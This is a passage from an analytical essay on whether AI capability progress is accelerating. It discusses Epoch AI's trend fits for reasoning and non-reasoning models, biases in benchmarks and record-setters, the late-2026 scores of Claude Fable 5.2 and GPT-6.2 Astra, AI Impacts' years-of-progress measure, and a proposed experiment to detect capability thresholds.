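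Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data before a cut-off date and measured its errors on later models. It then added one more observation, refitted the curve and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window validation. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cut-off, a horizon the researchers had chosen beforehand. Extra parameters don't automatically improve a curve's score, because a curve that fits noise will usually forecast badly.

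Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the three accelerating measures. The reasoning line started higher and rose about two to three times as fast, so the best description combined a jump in level with a change of slope. Epoch AI tested this ranking by removing single models or short blocks of data and checking whether another curve then ranked first. On individual measures, several accelerating curves did so often enough that they could not be ruled out, so the study gives no precise growth rate. This seriously limits long-range forecasts, because two straight lines and a hyperbola lead to very different predictions.

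A single straight line gave the best forecasts for WeirdML. The test restricts models to a setting that recent training has not targeted, which may be why progress on it didn't speed up. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a real change could easily go undetected. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

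Validation doesn't remove hindsight entirely, because the idea of separate lines came after reasoning models had done well. The forecasting windows also overlap, so one surprising model affects many of the errors. The label "reasoning model" covers several changes made within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power spent on each answer.

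An update with data to 1 September 2026 shows the two components more clearly. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning frontier has risen by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning frontier by 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

However, the slower rate for non-reasoning models averages a flat year with a fast one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus set the next record at 126.5. Over the following twelve months, non-reasoning models gained 11 points, nearly the pace of the reasoning models. This fits the earlier estimate of a break in April 2024, before any reasoning model was available, and weakens the case that reasoning alone caused the acceleration.

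GPT-4's score may also be too high. Its 90% interval runs from 121 to 130, and a version released three months later scored 122. If the original model's true score was near 122, the flat year would look much less flat, and the evidence for a break would be weaker.

### Shared benchmarks, record-setters and release dates

Agreement among these three measures is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent experiments, because the measures overlap. The capabilities index and the maths index both draw on mathematics benchmarks, and all three measures test many of the same models. If developers began tuning their models for this kind of test in 2024, all three measures would start rising faster, even if the models' usefulness elsewhere did not.

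Keeping only record-setting models introduces its own bias. Suppose measurement error has a standard deviation of 2 points, and several equally capable models come out in the same quarter. The best score will be 2.3 points too high on average among five models, and 3.7 points too high among twenty. Releasing more models, or releasing them more often, can therefore raise the record with no real improvement.

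Release dates add artificial steps to the record, and a company may finish a model months before releasing it. Epoch AI repeated its analysis with straight lines between successive records, and again with only the main numbered releases from three large companies. Its broad conclusions stayed the same, which is good evidence that release frequency didn't create the acceleration. Neither version can show what companies had developed but not yet released.

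A test's tasks can also be too short to measure the most capable models. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at about 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's collection took 30 hours. An acceleration beyond 30 hours would be hard to measure.

The answer also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Outside estimates put Mythos close to the existing trend on Epoch's index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, which Todd thinks probably includes more coding and agentic tasks, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Model rankings also vary by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was three points behind Claude Fable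 5.1.

### The scores of November 2026

The first clear test of the reasoning trend came on 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, compared with a previous high of 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to data from before September, gave about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was therefore about six points above the trend, or about five months ahead of it, but at the edge of the 90% range.

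Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon matched that score. A second developer reaching the same level makes a measurement fluke less likely, but the two scores are not fully independent because both depend on the same index.

That index had just switched to a new statistical method, described by Barry (2026) in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* and meant to give better estimates of uncertainty. Bogaart and colleagues report that the switch moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, which is too little to explain a six-point surprise. The strongest models might be more sensitive than the average suggests, and Tim H (2026) raises one possible reason in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. A logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite ability, so a perfect score has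 to be replaced by something slightly lower. Replacing it with 99% implies log-odds of 4.6, while 99.9% implies 6.9. Revisions can be large enough to matter here, since Lee had earlier put GPT-6 Astra's score at 166 instead of 169.

The months before the release also affect how sudden it looks. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June. By 1 September the trend line had reached 165, but no model in the data available then had beaten that record. Part of the autumn rise may have made up for a slow summer.

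Todd listed four explanations for Mythos that apply equally well here: chance or catching up with competitors, an unusually large increase in training compute, a general improvement in agentic skills, and AI speeding up its own development. He considered the first two most plausible for Mythos. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled makes the last more credible for Fable 5.2, but Bogaart and colleagues are right to call that model's score "just one data point".

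A high score also doesn't directly measure usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it sets for employees.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls an advance a discontinuity if it lifts a measure of progress well above the extrapolated trend. It gives the size of the jump as the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the past rate, which means more than index points to a reader who doesn't know the index. A jump in computer chess in 2007, for example, equaled a bit over five years of past progress.

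By this measure, the gap when reasoning models appeared was about nine months, and Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, found ten events in the history of technology that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The recent advances in AI are tiny by comparison, even though progress was already fast before them.

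Measuring a jump in years of past progress makes different technologies comparable, but the result depends on how the analyst extends the old trend. AI Impacts decides this by judgement. Suppose a measure reads 1, 2, 4 and 8 in successive years and then 64. If the analyst assumes continued doubling, the expected value was 16, and 64 is two years early. If the analyst extends the last year's gain of 4 in a straight line, the expected value was 12, and 64 is thirteen years early. A long stagnation also increases the number of years, because even a modest advance then equals many years of past progress.

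The measure also doesn't identify what caused a jump, and it captures a lasting change of slope poorly. AI Impacts' collection shows that large discontinuities happen, but it can't directly show how often, because the researchers went looking for them. The researchers think the base rate is extremely low and have found no convincing argument that AI is more prone to large jumps than other technologies, though they consider the question open.

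### A test that could tell them apart

A company or well-funded laboratory could test a single skill for a threshold much better than any analysis of released models can. It would start by training models close together in compute. Eleven models spaced a tenth of an order of magnitude apart cover a full order and take about 4.5 times as much compute as the largest alone. A half-order window would then contain about five models instead of none.

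Each model needs repeated runs, because the random seed alone can determine whether a network succeeds or fails. With twenty seeds per model, the whole set takes about 90 times as much compute as the largest run. That is feasible for small networks, and researchers could reduce the total by repeating only the runs near the transition. They should record the probability of the correct answer as well as the pass-or-fail score, and plot every run separately so that averaging doesn't blur individual jumps.

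Researchers would then repeat the experiment at several network sizes, with the same data and training method, to see whether the window narrows as the networks grow, as a sharp threshold requires. Before training the models in the middle of the range, they should write down the results they would expect from a step and from a smooth curve, because a curve adjusted afterwards can fit almost any result.

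Frontier models don't allow such an experiment, but people can still make forecasts. The ones here assume that the capabilities index keeps its present scale. If Fable 5.2 merely arrived early and the old trend of 14 points a year still holds, the record should rise little until the trend reaches 174 in about April 2027, and it should be near 182 in November 2027. If the level has jumped and the slope is unchanged, the record should be near 188 in November 2027. If the slope has doubled, it should be near 202. The first two forecasts are too close to tell apart using one new model, given a 90% range about ten points wide, but a doubled slope would be easy to detect.
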